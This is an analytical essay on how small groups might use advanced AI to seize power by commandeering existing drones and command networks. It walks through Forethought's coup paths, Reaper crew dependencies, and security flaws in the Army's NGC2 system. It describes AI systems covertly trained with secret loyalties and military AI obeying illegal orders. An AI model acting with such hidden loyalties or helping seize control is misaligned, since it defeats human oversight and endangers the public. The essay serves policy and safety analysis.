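# Taking Over a State's Existing Networked Weapons, Surveillance and Command Systems

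## The argument that armed force can be taken over instead of built

A coup d'état is an illegal seizure of a state's government by a small group, usually one that already commands part of the state's army. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, according to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), but established democracies have rarely seen even an attempt. Some researchers argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could change this, because it might let one person or a handful of people do what used to require many soldiers and officials to cooperate.

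A small group could try to commandeer armed force or surveillance, which means taking control of what a state already has instead of building its own. Armies fly drones, commanders follow battles on shared software, and police departments watch cities through linked cameras. Whether a small group could commandeer such systems, and keep them long enough to matter, depends on how the machines work and on the people who run them.

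### The sceptical argument and the reply

Sceptics doubt that AI alone could put a small group in power, because seizing a state takes physical force or a believable threat of it. Such force, they argue, requires factories, weapons and soldiers. A few people in a company or a ministry have none of these, and an AI system, however capable, is software in a data centre.

In a report for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar accept that building a serious military force is currently slow, visible work that occupies many people. They expect that a state would notice a private army and shut it down long before it could challenge the national one. But they dispute that a group has to build a force at all, because the state has already paid for an army, and if that army takes its orders over a network, the group needs only to take control of it.

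Seizing power may not require control of much of the armed forces, either. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. Davidson explained why in a later podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. On Singh's account, soldiers do not want to fight one another, so each tries to end up on the winning side. The plotters capture a radio station, occupy some important buildings, and announce that the senior generals support them, which can work if nobody contradicts the claim. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could win this way even if the majority preferred the old government, because its members could not safely find out that the others preferred it too.

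Singh's account means that the reply requires less force, but it also makes success depend on what soldiers believe. A battalion at the radio station is evidence that part of the army has changed sides, whereas a squadron of hijacked drones is evidence only of a break-in, and officers might well rally against whoever was behind it.

### Watching, blocking and directing

"Control" in the reply can mean watching (seeing the information a system collects), blocking (stopping it from working) or directing (making it do what one wants). In an office building with electronic door locks, a person who reads the door records to learn who came in and when is watching. Someone who disables the locks' computer so that no badge opens any door is blocking, and someone who opens and closes particular doors at will is directing.

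Each level is usually harder to achieve than the one before. Watching requires only a copy of information that already flows through the system, and it can go on for months because nothing stops working and the owner has no reason to look. Blocking requires disrupting the system at a single point, in the power supply, the radio signal or the software. The owner notices quickly but still has to repair the system. Directing requires the whole chain to work. The machine must have fuel and ammunition, the commands must be in a format it accepts, and the staff nearby must go along or suspect nothing. Every order also risks alerting the owner. The ranking has exceptions, since jamming an encrypted radio signal can be easier than reading it.

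To carry out a coup, plotters must be able to direct the systems for more than a few minutes. A spy tries to stay unnoticed and a saboteur can leave once the damage is done, but someone seizing power has to give visible orders inside the owner's territory while the owner tries to stop them. The owner can change the codes, switch off transmitters, withhold fuel, send soldiers to the hangar or destroy the machines. If Singh is right, the plotters must hold out at least until the other units have accepted the result, which could take hours. They need to keep control for longer if they are to govern. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back because of widespread dissatisfaction, and he adds that very powerful AI might weaken this check by replacing the people whose cooperation a country needs.

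*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) does not distinguish between blocking and directing military systems when it explains why cyber-attacks would appeal to a country's enemies. It describes such attacks as both disabling a country's military power and giving the attacker control of it. Only an attack that lets the attacker direct the systems does both. An attack that only blocks them gives the attacker no force of his own, although it can still help a coup by keeping loyal units out of the way.

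### Four routes to control

A person can reach any of these levels through intrusion from outside, misuse of an insider's access, a supplier's actions, or orders from someone with formal authority. In the office building, an intruder breaks into the lock system over the internet. An insider, such as the night guard, uses his own badge to let friends in. The supplier that runs the locks remotely can suspend the service. The building manager has the formal authority to tell the guard to lock a tenant out.

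An intruder has to defeat the security, while insiders and suppliers already have some access that they can misuse or withdraw. The manager has formal authority and needs no technical attack, only a guard who obeys. Formal authority is therefore the shortest way to direct armed force as long as people comply, but it is also the most exposed to their refusal.

Military systems depend heavily on the connections between people and machines. One of these is the datalink, the radio or satellite connection that carries commands to a vehicle and sends its pictures back. An outsider who can read the datalink can see what the vehicle sends, and interrupting it can block the owner's commands. To direct the vehicle, he would have to send commands that it accepts as its owner's, which the codes protecting military links are designed to prevent.

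Command-and-control software gathers reports and sensor data, shows them to commanders and passes orders to units. A person who tampers with it can change what officers believe. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a group of officers hacks an AI system that most of the military relies on for strategic advice. The system then tells everyone at the same time that a coup has broad support and has already happened. This would produce the shift in expectations that Singh describes, even though the officers had captured no weapons.

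An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and the outside world. It keeps out strangers working remotely, but people still have to bring in data, repairs and new software, so insiders and suppliers keep some access. An air gap also doesn't protect against orders from someone the staff obey.

### What Forethought's report claims

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar assume AI far more capable than any that existed when they published in April 2025. This AI surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence (breaking into other people's computer systems), and can run robots that replace soldiers. They think such AI would add three risk factors for coups.

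Three factors could help someone take over a state's armed force instead of building their own. The first is an AI workforce loyal to a single person. It could replace the soldiers and civil servants on whom even dictators now depend, and whose reluctance to carry out illegal orders limits what a leader can do. The second is secret loyalty. The head of an AI company might have its systems trained to serve him covertly and to build the same loyalty into their successors, eventually including the systems inside military equipment. The third is exclusive access, where a few people hold capabilities that nobody else can match. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that the most advanced systems will exist first inside the companies that develop them, where power could accumulate without outsiders detecting it.

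The Forethought paper uses these factors to derive four ways to stage a coup with military AI. The table lists them and adds which of the four routes each one mainly uses.

| Path | What happens | Force used | Main route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | Military robots obey a leader even when his orders are illegal | Existing | Formal authority |
| Secret loyalties | Robots pass the army's tests and later obey someone outside the chain of command | Existing | Supplier |
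| Hacking | Plotters disable some military systems and seize others | Existing | Intrusion |
| Secret build-out | AI designs and manufactures a private force | New | None |

Three of the paths therefore involve taking over existing armed force, and only the secret build-out is an attempt to build a separate army, as the sceptic demands. Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, makes the same distinction between subverting existing military structures and "self-built hard power", and adds a third danger, that elected leaders could use AI to dismantle checks and balances.

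But the three commandeering paths also depend on replacing people. All of them start from an army that has already widely deployed fully autonomous systems to do the work of soldiers. Forethought says that militaries were vulnerable to cyber-attack in 2025, but that the systems of the time were neither autonomous nor widespread enough for hacking to enable a coup. The claim that a small group could take over today's networked armies is therefore stronger than Forethought's.

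Hacking is also difficult because the plotters would need to control many systems at once. The paper gives two reasons this might be possible. A group with a large lead in cyber capability could find weaknesses in many different systems at once. And if a single AI project designed most of the army's equipment in a hurry, it might reuse software, so that a few flaws would give access to most of the arsenal. But in the AXRP interview, Davidson said he expects an automated military to contain hundreds of AI systems running hundreds of kinds of equipment, while contractors review the designs and security staff look for foreign infiltration. Hidden control over all of it might be impossible for a company to achieve. The difficulty depends mainly on how much the systems have in common, which is partly a matter of procurement. Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several independent providers.

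Davidson saw a clearer danger from a head of state, who could argue openly that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief and push the policy through without a superhuman strategist or hacker. He found exclusive access alone "a lot less clear" and thought its most obvious use would be to get loyal systems installed. He knew of no arms manufacturer that had staged a coup. His explanation was that weapons need soldiers, who are trained by the military and committed to the law, and that several manufacturers would have to conspire. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and a single dominant AI developer would not have to conspire with others.

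In a conversation with Qureshi for the organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar has since suggested that an elite with powerful AI could concentrate power to an extreme degree without any coup, and so without needing to commandeer armed force. Elections might continue while a handful of people made the decisions that mattered.

### Cheaper break-ins and absent operators

The reply to the sceptic conflates two possible effects of AI. AI could make break-ins easier, and it could replace the operators who might refuse an order.

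Evidence that break-ins are becoming easier grew in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic limited access to its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) reports that the company said the model was good enough at finding and exploiting serious software flaws to justify the restriction. The following month, a post on the forum LessWrong, *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, applied this to Forethought's argument. It mainly argues that such models reduce the number of people needed to cause targeted disruption, and that hacking autonomous military systems now feels closer to a near-term threat than to speculation.

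The post's own scenario is more modest. A small group gets early or privileged access to AI with advanced cyber capabilities, finds weaknesses in politically important infrastructure, and times a disruption to coincide with an electoral, military or succession crisis. The disruption weakens public trust and coordination between institutions. The group then uses its existing political, bureaucratic or security contacts to claim authority while defenders struggle to respond. According to the post, Mythos makes the steps up to the timed disruption more plausible. Those steps amount to watching and blocking. Nobody in the scenario directs a captured weapon, and the group still needs people to choose to cooperate before it can seize power. One commenter, who identifies as a hacker, objected that motivated people can already break into important systems with ordinary tools, and that the exploit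 is rarely decisive.

Defenders can use the same capabilities. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave companies such as Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase access to Mythos so they could find and repair flaws before comparable models spread. The LessWrong post describes this as a welcome precedent, but argues that the more immediate danger is the choice of who gets access, which a private company made without agreed rules.

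Replacing operators is a separate change that requires no hacking. It strengthens whoever already has formal authority and helps a disloyal supplier, because it removes people who could refuse orders, as some crews did in Turkey in 2016. Even impressive results from AI hacking tests are therefore little help in assessing it. The relevant evidence is how many people are still needed to carry out an order, and what they can do to stop it.

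Easier break-ins and the removal of crews would be most dangerous together. While crews remain, they can withhold fuel from a weapon that an intruder controls, or disconnect it, so a break-in mostly allows surveillance and disruption. Once the crews have gone, there may be nobody on the spot to resist. Forethought suggests two safeguards: no individual should command enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup, and the weapons should have a remote off-switch, under human control, that does not depend on the AI's own judgement. The off-switch would let people stop a force that they no longer operate. It would also need protection, since anyone who captured it could disarm the state.

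## The Reaper drone and the people it still needs

The MQ-9 Reaper is a propeller-driven drone that the US Air Force has flown over war zones since 2007. It typically carries up to eight Hellfire missiles. Its crew works remotely, and the pilot may sit on another continent. People at several sites have to do their jobs before it can fire. The Reaper looks like one of the easiest remotely operated American weapons to commandeer, because nobody on board can refuse an order and every command arrives by radio, but anyone who took it over would still need that work done to fire it.

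### From the hangar to the strike

Planning starts well before take-off. In an article by Air Force Reserve Command, an officer of the 432nd Wing says his operations centre first has to find enough people to fly the aircraft, then arrange a launch site and ground control stations, the cockpits from which crews fly remotely. Other offices check that the weapons suit the mission and that the crew has trained to use them. Staff in all of these offices would probably question an unscheduled flight.

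Maintainers then inspect and fuel the aircraft, and weapons loaders attach the missiles and remove the safety pins. They can stop a mission by not doing this work, since the aircraft can't be fueled remotely. They might also wonder why a flight over their own country needs live missiles, though they don't usually know what the crew will aim at.

A launch crew of a pilot and a sensor operator at the airfield controls the Reaper's takeoff over a direct radio link, because a satellite link adds a delay of about a second, which makes hand-flown landings dangerous. Once the aircraft is up, the launch crew hands it over by satellite to a second pilot and sensor operator, often at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. The two crews coordinate the handover, so each could notice if strangers were at the other end. The satellite may belong to a commercial operator, which could cut the link.

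The pilot flies the aircraft remotely while the sensor operator controls its cameras and the laser that guides its missiles. According to Air Force Reserve Command, people in every job work in rotating shifts, because the patrol continues when one aircraft lands and another replaces it. A plot that relied on one disloyal crew would have to finish before the next shift arrived, or recruit that shift too.

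Intelligence analysts elsewhere watch the same video and tell the crew what they see, so they could report that the aircraft is over the wrong city. An officer authorized to approve strikes then decides whether the crew may fire, and when troops are nearby, a controller on the ground usually has to clear the attack as well. Once the attack is approved, the pilot fires and the sensor operator holds the laser on the target until the missile hits. Either crew member can refuse, and the sensor operator can still move the laser away while the missile is in flight.

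The officer's approval is an order, though, and does not unlock the weapon as a code unlocks a nuclear bomb. A pilot and sensor operator who already had a loaded Reaper in the air could fire without it. The officer and the analysts would find out quickly, but perhaps only after the first missile had landed. The safeguards against a disloyal crew are therefore the cooperation required for all the earlier steps and other people's ability to react.

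The Air Force needed about 170 people in all for one continuous patrol by Reapers or their smaller predecessor, the Predator, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges*. A continuous patrol keeps one aircraft on station day and night while others travel, refuel or undergo repairs. The figure predates the Predator's retirement in 2018, so it indicates the scale but may not match today's staffing. An Air Force spokesman told the magazine that a patrol by the Global Hawk, a larger, unarmed surveillance drone, needed about 260 people, including some 160 to analyze its images. He warned against comparing the two directly, but the number of analysts shows how much of the work can be done by people who don't fly the aircraft.

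Trained crews have also been scarce. In 2019 the Air Force had 919 sensor operators for 1,277 authorised positions, a shortfall of 28 percent, according to an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in Air Force Times' *Air Force doesn't have enough drone pilots or sensor operators, GAO says* (2020). Mitchell Institute's *Reimagining the MQ-9 Reaper* (2021) described the aircraft and their crews as almost entirely committed to existing missions. Someone trying to seize a Reaper fleet could not count on finding a spare crew, but the shortage also gives the Air Force an ordinary reason to automate the crews' work.

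### Why steering is harder than viewing

Anyone in the right area with a suitable receiver can watch a video signal unnoticed unless the owner encrypts it, which means scrambling it so that only people with a secret key can read it.

Steering is harder because the aircraft can check who sent a command. Encryption hides the content of commands, while authentication shows whether they came from someone with the right key. An outsider who sends a false command without the key should fail, even if he knows exactly how the aircraft flies. Video and commands also travel in opposite directions and can be protected separately, so being able to watch the video does not let anyone send commands. The direct radio link used at the airfield is also separate from the satellite link used for the rest of the mission.

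Jamming a Reaper's link doesn't let an attacker steer it. A Reaper that loses its link follows a route its crew programmed in advance, usually towards a place where a crew can regain contact. It doesn't switch to the strongest transmitter or pick its own targets. If contact never returns, the owner can destroy the aircraft. In September 2009, an American fighter shot down a Reaper over northern Afghanistan after the drone's crew lost control of it and it headed for the border.

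### Three security failures

In December 2009 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that American forces had found recorded drone video on the laptops of militants in Iraq. The militants had picked up the unencrypted feeds with commercial software that cost as little as $26. The video could have shown them which roads and houses were under surveillance. Officials said they had no evidence that anyone had taken control of an aircraft or interfered with a flight. The military had long known about the weakness but chose to leave the feeds unencrypted, which made the video easier to share with troops on the ground. The Pentagon began encrypting the feeds, but slowly. In 2012 *Wired* reported that more than half of the Predator and Reaper fleet still lacked full protection, and that the work would last until 2014.

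The 2011 incident at Creech came closer to the flight controls. *Wired* reported that October that malware on the base's drone systems was recording pilots' keystrokes and that technicians had trouble removing it. The Air Force gave a milder account a few days later, saying that a common password-stealing program had arrived on portable hard drives and infected a support network separate from the flight controls. It said the program could not transmit video or damage data, and that pilots had been able to fly safely throughout.

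The two accounts differ on how serious the infection was, but neither reports a stolen video, a blocked flight or a false command. At most, the software was a failed attempt at spying, and it may not have been aimed at drones. According to *Wired*, drone units around the world received orders to stop using removable drives. The infection shows that software can reach machines close to the controls without an internet connection. To take control of a drone, it would still have had to cross into the flight system and send commands that the aircraft accepted, while a crew was watching.

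Iran's capture of an RQ-170 Sentinel in December 2011 is the only one of the three that may have involved directing an aircraft. The RQ-170 is an unarmed American stealth drone, and this one was flying surveillance missions from Afghanistan for the Central Intelligence Agency. Iran showed it on television, largely intact. Iranian officials said their electronic warfare unit had brought it down. An Iranian engineer, speaking anonymously to the *Christian Science Monitor*, claimed that Iran had cut the drone's link and misled its navigation so that it landed in Iran as if at its own base. American officials blamed a malfunction.

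The good condition of the aircraft fits the Iranian account. But Iran covered the underside in its footage, which suggests a rough landing. Military navigation signals are also encrypted, unlike civilian ones. In 2012 Todd Humphreys and colleagues at the University of Texas misled a small helicopter drone with false satellite signals, but that drone used civilian signals. The malfunction explanation requires fewer assumptions, but the public evidence does not settle the question.

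If the drone malfunctioned, Iran never controlled it in flight and only collected it afterwards. If the engineer was right, Iran chose where it came down, which is much less control than flying it on a new mission. Either way, Iran gained a design that it later copied. The United States has not said publicly what it changed on its other drones.

### What automation removes

All three failures left the chain of people in place, and automation is now shortening it. Reapers can already take off and land automatically, which reduces the need for a pilot at the airfield. Plans for the current version, the MQ-9A, include launching and recovering the aircraft with a laptop, so that no aircrew has to travel to a forward airfield, and a control mode in which one pilot handles up to six aircraft. Each aircraft in the air currently requires two people. One pilot can probably supervise six only while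 most of them are cruising or circling, because a strike demands close attention.

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme uses a different design. Its jet-powered drones are meant to accompany fighters, and a pilot busy with his own aircraft cannot fly a second one by hand, so he gives the drone a task and its software works out the manoeuvres. In 2022 the Air Force envisaged up to five such drones for each pilot, according to The War Zone's *New Details On The Secretive Air Force Plan For Teaming Fighter Pilots*.

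Tests have not reached that ratio. In February 2026 an F-22 pilot directed one MQ-20, a General Atomics drone standing in for the future aircraft. An earlier trial had used a tablet, which a company executive admitted was very hard to manage while flying a jet, according to SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots*. In October another F-22 pilot gave broad instructions to a single YFQ-44A, built by Anduril, which carried out simulated combat tasks. So the latest demonstrated ratio is one drone to one pilot, who is also flying a fighter. But production has begun to follow the tests. Anduril and General Atomics received contracts in June, and the Air Force wants 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032 and 1,000 in all, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*.

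Much remains undecided, including how the drones will get permission to use weapons and what they will do when communications fail. Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone* lists both among the hurdles, along with maintenance and weapons handling. A Reaper that loses its link becomes harmless fairly soon, but a drone that carried on with its last task would be harder both for an intruder to redirect and for its owner to call back.

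The Pentagon plans to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, by October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that its planners want new powers from Congress, but that the defense secretary could delegate existing ones if Congress does not act. The memo deals mostly with building and fielding drones and does not specify who would order strikes. If the command also controlled operations, it would conflict with Forethought's advice that no individual should command enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup.

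### Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, is the Pentagon's main policy on how much a weapon may do by itself. The January 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot. It allows autonomous weapons that pass review, and it defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator.

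Two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and senior officials must approve it again before the military fields it. Exemptions include supervised systems that defend bases or drones against incoming attacks, and semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode. Semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets that an operator has selected. The Air Force calls its new drone wingmen semi-autonomous, so their exact classification could decide whether they need the senior review. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says people routinely mix up these categories. Outsiders can't easily check which weapons have been reviewed, because the Pentagon declines to say, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon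 reviews* (2023).

The directive helps somewhat against an intruder, because it requires protection against tampering, sound cybersecurity and clear procedures for switching functions off. It helps much less against someone with formal authority, because the approving officials all serve under the president, who can also have the policy rewritten.

President Trump ordered such a rewrite on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days and required yearly reviews after that. The new version must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command". That would rule out secret loyalty to an outsider, but it does not settle what a weapon should do with an illegal order from the top. The memorandum does hold commanders responsible for keeping the use of AI within the Constitution. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) asked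 how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or weakened human judgement.

The deadline fell on 3 September. No replacement appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest known version. Targeting guidance that the military approved in April goes further than that text. Under the guidance, AI is expected to start actions while people monitor it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The Pentagon replied that a human is always involved in critical decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

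Written policy also depends on people to apply it. When the GAO surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) adds that the office in charge of teaching those principles had filled three of its ten positions. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the principles are nonbinding guidance.

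Congress could put firmer limits into law. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would extend the directive to software that plans missions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), the House passed its bill 216 to 212 in July, but the Senate had not taken up its own version by mid-November, and both bills expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress finishes them.

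### Ten aircraft, with and without automation

Putting ten armed Reapers over a capital for a single flight would take ten pilots and ten sensor operators at the controls. One launch crew of two can send the aircraft up in turn, and two ground teams of five might fuel and arm five aircraft each. The ground-crew numbers are rough assumptions, and the count leaves out analysts, planners and the people who manage the encryption keys.

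In the automated version, each pilot controls up to six aircraft, software points the cameras, and the aircraft take off and land by themselves.

| People needed for one flight by ten aircraft | Present arrangement | Automated arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 10 | 2 |
| Sensor operators | 10 | 0 |
| Launch crew | 2 | 0 |
| Maintainers and weapons loaders | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 32 | 12 |

The total falls by nearly two-thirds, and the number of people who can see the target and refuse to fire falls even more steeply, from twenty to two. The ten who remain on the ground could still stop the mission if they knew its purpose, but they finish their work before the aircraft leaves, and a false order that looked routine might be enough to get them to do that work.

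Keeping ten aircraft over the city day and night is far harder. Each patrol takes 170 people, so ten take about 1,700. Only 60 of them work at the controls, over three shifts a day. Having one pilot fly six aircraft would cut that 60 to 6, a saving of only 54 people, so a plotter would also have to automate the analysis and maintenance or do without much of it. If he only wants to frighten the city, he may not care about careful analysis, but he would still need maintenance because even a lightly loaded Reaper has to land after little more than a day.

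He may not have that long. The Reaper is slow and has little protection against air defences. American officials told the Associated Press in April 2025 that the Houthi movement in Yemen had shot down seven in less than six weeks, and loyal units of the US Air Force would have much better weapons than the Houthis. Any aircraft that survived would return for fuel and missiles to the same ground crews, who would by then know what the first flight had been for.

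## The US Army's new command network

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the set of radios, computers and software that the US Army plans to use to run its battles. It carries reports from soldiers, drones and other sensors to commanders, and carries the commanders' orders back to their units. A plotter who took over NGC2 would not directly control any weapon, whereas hijacking a Reaper drone would give him one aircraft. But he might be able to deceive or silence the people who control thousands of weapons, including howitzers and tanks that nobody can operate remotely.

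The Army has long used separate systems for artillery, supply, airspace and other tasks. Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, a senior officer responsible for the Army's networks, said in October 2025 that NGC2 replaces 13 of them (MeriTalk, 2025). The eventual aim is a battle network, which joins sensors, command-and-control software and weapons so that any sensor can send data to any weapon.

### From a sighting to an order to fire

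NGC2 has four layers. Almost nine-tenths of the money the Army requested for these layers in fiscal year 2026 was for radios and computers, according to GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026). About 4 percent was for the data layer, which every application draws on.

| Layer | What it does | Request for 2026 (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | Carries data between users by radio and satellite | 1,742 |
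| Infrastructure | Stores and processes data, in the cloud and in the field | 1,211 |
| Data | Gives all applications a common source of information | 140 |
| Applications | Provides the maps and planning tools that soldiers use | 215 |

Suppose a drone films a vehicle behind a hill. Its report travels over the transport layer, which can also use a private 5G network. Computers in vehicles and command posts store the report so that a unit can keep working if it loses contact with the cloud. The data layer makes the report available in a common form, so the map, artillery and supply programs can all use the same entry. Previously, a soldier might have had to retype it from one system into another.

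Someone then has to choose a target. The 4th Infantry Division, which has tested NGC2 at Fort Carson in Colorado, trained AI models to search sensor data and suggest targets. Its commander reviews the suggestions and decides whether to fire, according to Heininger (2025), in *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*. Staff also have to check that no friendly troops or aircraft are in the way. The order then goes to artillery soldiers, who use the Artillery Execution Suite application to work out how to aim the guns. The M777 howitzer used in these trials cannot load itself. Its crew lifts in the shell and propellant and pulls a cord to fire.

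Anduril, the drone and software company that leads the work, said soldiers at Fort Carson fired 26 live missions this way in September 2025. It said they fired "in seconds", while crews with older equipment struggled with delays. Much of the time saved is presumably time staff used to spend passing messages. Somebody could also question an order during that time, so a faster network can weaken human checks even if it removes nobody from the chain.

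### From two suppliers to one

By August 2026, NGC2 had brought together more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*. Soldiers reach them through a single interface built around Lattice, Anduril's software. The applications cover radio communications, electronic warfare, planning, drones and unit tracking.

The Army had been testing two versions of the system, Anduril's with the 4th Infantry Division and Lockheed Martin's with the 25th. On 22 June 2026 it announced a common data baseline, a single data layer for both divisions and later users. Anduril leads it together with Palantir, a data-analysis company, and a smaller firm called Raft, according to the Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). Anduril and Palantir also provide the tools for distributing software. DefenseScoop reported that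 Lockheed, previously Anduril's competitor, now helps install Anduril's product.

The Army still buys applications from many independent suppliers, as Forethought advises for military AI. In October it hired nine more companies to write them, for $93.6 million, according to *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (Ceder, 2026). But it has gone from two suppliers to one team for the data layer that the applications share. Anduril itself argues that no single company should control every part of the Army's command system, according to *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (Lawrence, 2026). Having many application vendors limits Anduril's commercial power more than its technical reach, because their programs depend on the data layer.

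NGC2 does not yet reach most of the Army. The 4th Infantry Division has the full system and the 25th has part of it. In September 2026 III Armored Corps, based in Texas, became the first unit to give up an older network for NGC2 under a consolidated rollout, according to Lawrence (2026), in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*. I Corps, which commands soldiers across the Pacific region, is next. The Army tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032, but GAO found that it had neither a schedule naming the units nor an estimate of the full cost. Integration is also incomplete where the system is in use. During a large test in the Mojave Desert in July 2026, soldiers used new drones that were not connected to NGC2, so someone who captured the network then would not have gained control of those drones through it.

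### The memo of September 2025

The most serious public criticism of NGC2's security came from inside the Army. Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, assessed the first prototype in a memo dated 5 September 2025, seven weeks after the Army announced Anduril's $99.6 million prototype contract.

Chiulli wrote that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk". Any authorised user could open all its applications and data, regardless of clearance or need, and the system kept no log of what users did. It also ran other companies' programs that the Army had not assessed for security. Stone (2025) reports in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* that one of these programs had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had over 200 possible weaknesses awaiting review. Chiulli thought an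 enemy was likely to gain lasting, undetected access.

These flaws would have helped a disloyal insider at least as much as a foreign hacker. A soldier with an ordinary account could have read secret plans, and the Army would have had no record of it. The flaws would mostly have allowed spying. Someone with access to every application might also have reached the artillery software, but would still have had to convince the soldiers at the guns that a false order was real.

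Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that it had already dealt with the concerns as part of normal development. Its founder, Palmer Luckey, said the company had switched on existing Lattice features that the first prototype lacked, according to Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025). He also accused whoever leaked the memo of bad faith. Palantir said that nobody had found any vulnerabilities in its platform.

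Luckey's explanation is plausible for the access controls and the missing logs, since business software commonly includes both access controls and logging. It does not explain how Anduril would have repaired flaws in other companies' code. Palantir's reply covers only Palantir's product, so it could be true even if every finding in the memo was correct.

Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, told Reuters in early October that many of the problems had taken only days or weeks to fix and that he thought one application still had vulnerabilities. He presented the memo as part of a process for finding and ranking such problems. That description has some merit, since the Army's own reviewer found the flaws while the system was still a prototype in a single division. But the Army was already using the prototype with live weapons. On 16 September, eleven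 days after the memo's date, one of the division's batteries fired howitzers in the first of a series of NGC2 trials.

The Army's under secretary, Mike Obadal, objected to the memo for another reason, saying that "writing a memo is not how we're going to do business" and that the concerns belonged in a conversation with the right people. Conversations may get flaws fixed faster, but they leave less for auditors and Congress to examine. Collins (2025), in *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*, reports that the memo itself included a complaint about a "rush" to add capabilities without real oversight.

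### Security testing since the memo

Joe Welch, who oversees the Army's modernisation of command and control, told Axios that every application now goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before it enters the system. The Army has excluded vendors that could not meet its security requirements. Army Cyber Command, which defends the service's networks, also assessed NGC2's defences during the field tests and passed its findings to the developers.

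The largest known exercise of this kind before the desert test was Ivy Mass, in May 2026. The 4th Infantry Division used over 160 field computers, 2,500 other devices and 40 applications while facing simulated cyber and electronic attacks, according to Military Times' *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army’s next-gen battlefield command system* (2026). In another recent test, monitoring tools detected unusual behavior in one application and automatically isolated it while investigators looked for signs of a break-in. Chiulli had found no record of users' activity, so this suggests progress, although monitoring an application is different from detecting a trusted officer misusing his account.

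Few results are available. Officials have described the exercises without saying how often the simulated attackers got in or what they could do once inside. After an exercise in early 2026, the Army's test command judged the radio and satellite links resilient, but the exercise did not test their limits. The command left a review of the system's vulnerabilities to later events, according to GAO, whose own audit examined schedule and cost. Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands the 4th Infantry Division, called the system "functional but not optimized" after the July test, as quoted in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026).

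Army Cyber Command began building AI agents in April 2026 to help run, defend and attack networks. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) quotes its commander as saying that a person checks all the agents' work for now, but that they will get more independence as they prove reliable. An agent allowed to isolate suspicious programs could catch an intruder much sooner than a person would, but an attacker who subverted it could use the same permission to cut off programs that work properly.

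### Whether integration creates a single point of capture

A plotter facing 13 separate command systems would have to break into each of them. With NGC2 he might need to succeed only once.

Early users had to type long passwords repeatedly, in combat gloves and inside moving vehicles. Commanders had the vendors redesign the process so that soldiers log in once, with further checks in the background. This is sensible, but it makes a stolen account more useful to an intruder. The size of that increase depends on whether the software limits each user to what his job requires, which the 2025 prototype failed to do. The military also keeps information at different levels of secrecy on separate networks, called classified enclaves. These confine an intruder to one part of the system, provided that programs handling data from several levels enforce the same boundaries.

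If someone alters a unit's position in one of several separate systems, an alert officer may notice that it disagrees with the others. If every map draws on the same altered entry, all the maps will show the same error. Logs can help investigators discover who made the change, but perhaps only after commanders have acted on it. Because a coup may be over in a day, logs are less likely to deter an insider who expects to be in power by then than one who fears punishment.

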